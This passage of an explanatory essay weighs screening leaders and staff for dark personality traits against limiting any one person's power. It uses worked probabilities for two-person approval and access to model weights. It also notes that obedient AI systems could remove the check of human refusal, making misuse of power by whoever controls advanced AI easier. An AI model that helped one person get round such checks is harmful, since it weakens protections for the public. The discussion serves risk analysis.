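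The possible benefit of screening depends on how much more dangerous malevolent leaders are than other leaders. Suppose 4 per cent of leaders are malevolent and are ten times as likely as other leaders to cause a disaster. A perfect screen that replaced them all with ordinary people would prevent only about a quarter of the disasters. If malevolent leaders were 100 times as likely to cause one, it would prevent about 80 per cent. No study described here reliably estimates how much more likely they are to cause a disaster.

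### Screening or limiting power

The alternative is to stop any one person from doing great harm alone, whatever their character. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann on decentralised ways to reduce such risks, opens with a passage from James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Madison wanted a government that could control its people but also had to control itself. Althaus and Baumann agree that checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy already do much to prevent one person from causing great harm. Buhler's list of possible measures includes limiting access to sensitive information and preventing anyone from taking a crucial decision alone.

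For staff, limiting access can achieve more than screening. The table shows the chance that at least one person who could act alone has a dark trait. It assumes that 4 per cent of applicants have the trait, and that screening lowers this to 1 in 109, as in the earlier base case.

| People who could act alone | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 60% |
| 10 | 34% | 9% |
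| 1 | 4% | 0.9% |

If 100 people could copy a company's model weights, cutting the number to 10 would reduce the chance that any of them has a dark trait more than screening all 100 would. Doing both would reduce it further. This is not the chance of a theft, because most people with a dark trait would never steal anything. Limiting access also protects against careless staff and people under pressure from a foreign state, whom a test for dark traits would miss.

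Limits on people at the top of an organisation only work if the people who enforce them are independent. Suppose a chief executive needs a second person's approval for any dangerous order, and 4 per cent of chief executives would give one. If the second person were appointed independently and also had a 4 per cent chance of agreeing, 1 in 625 pairs would carry out the order. If the chief executive picked someone who would agree half the time, 1 in 50 would. If the chief executive were screened but needed no second approval, the order would be carried out in 1 in 109 cases.

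Until now, a leader who wanted to do something terrible has needed many people to help, and some of them might refuse. Advanced AI could weaken this protection. If AI systems did most of the work and obeyed the leader, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. Limits on the AI systems themselves would then matter more, but *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that AI companies have often not put safeguards in place for internal use.

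A review of scandals at nonprofits, quoted by Diane in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that researchers had studied only preventive methods aimed at the organisation, such as audits and internal controls. The reviewers thought that evaluating individual staff could help too.

Screening is most useful for people who could remove limits on the power of those controlling advanced AI, such as directors who can change a company's voting rules or officials who appoint the auditors. These people usually need someone's approval to take their positions, so the methods in the earlier sections can be used to screen them. A founder or an elected leader can often avoid screening, so limits on their power have to be in place before they take control.
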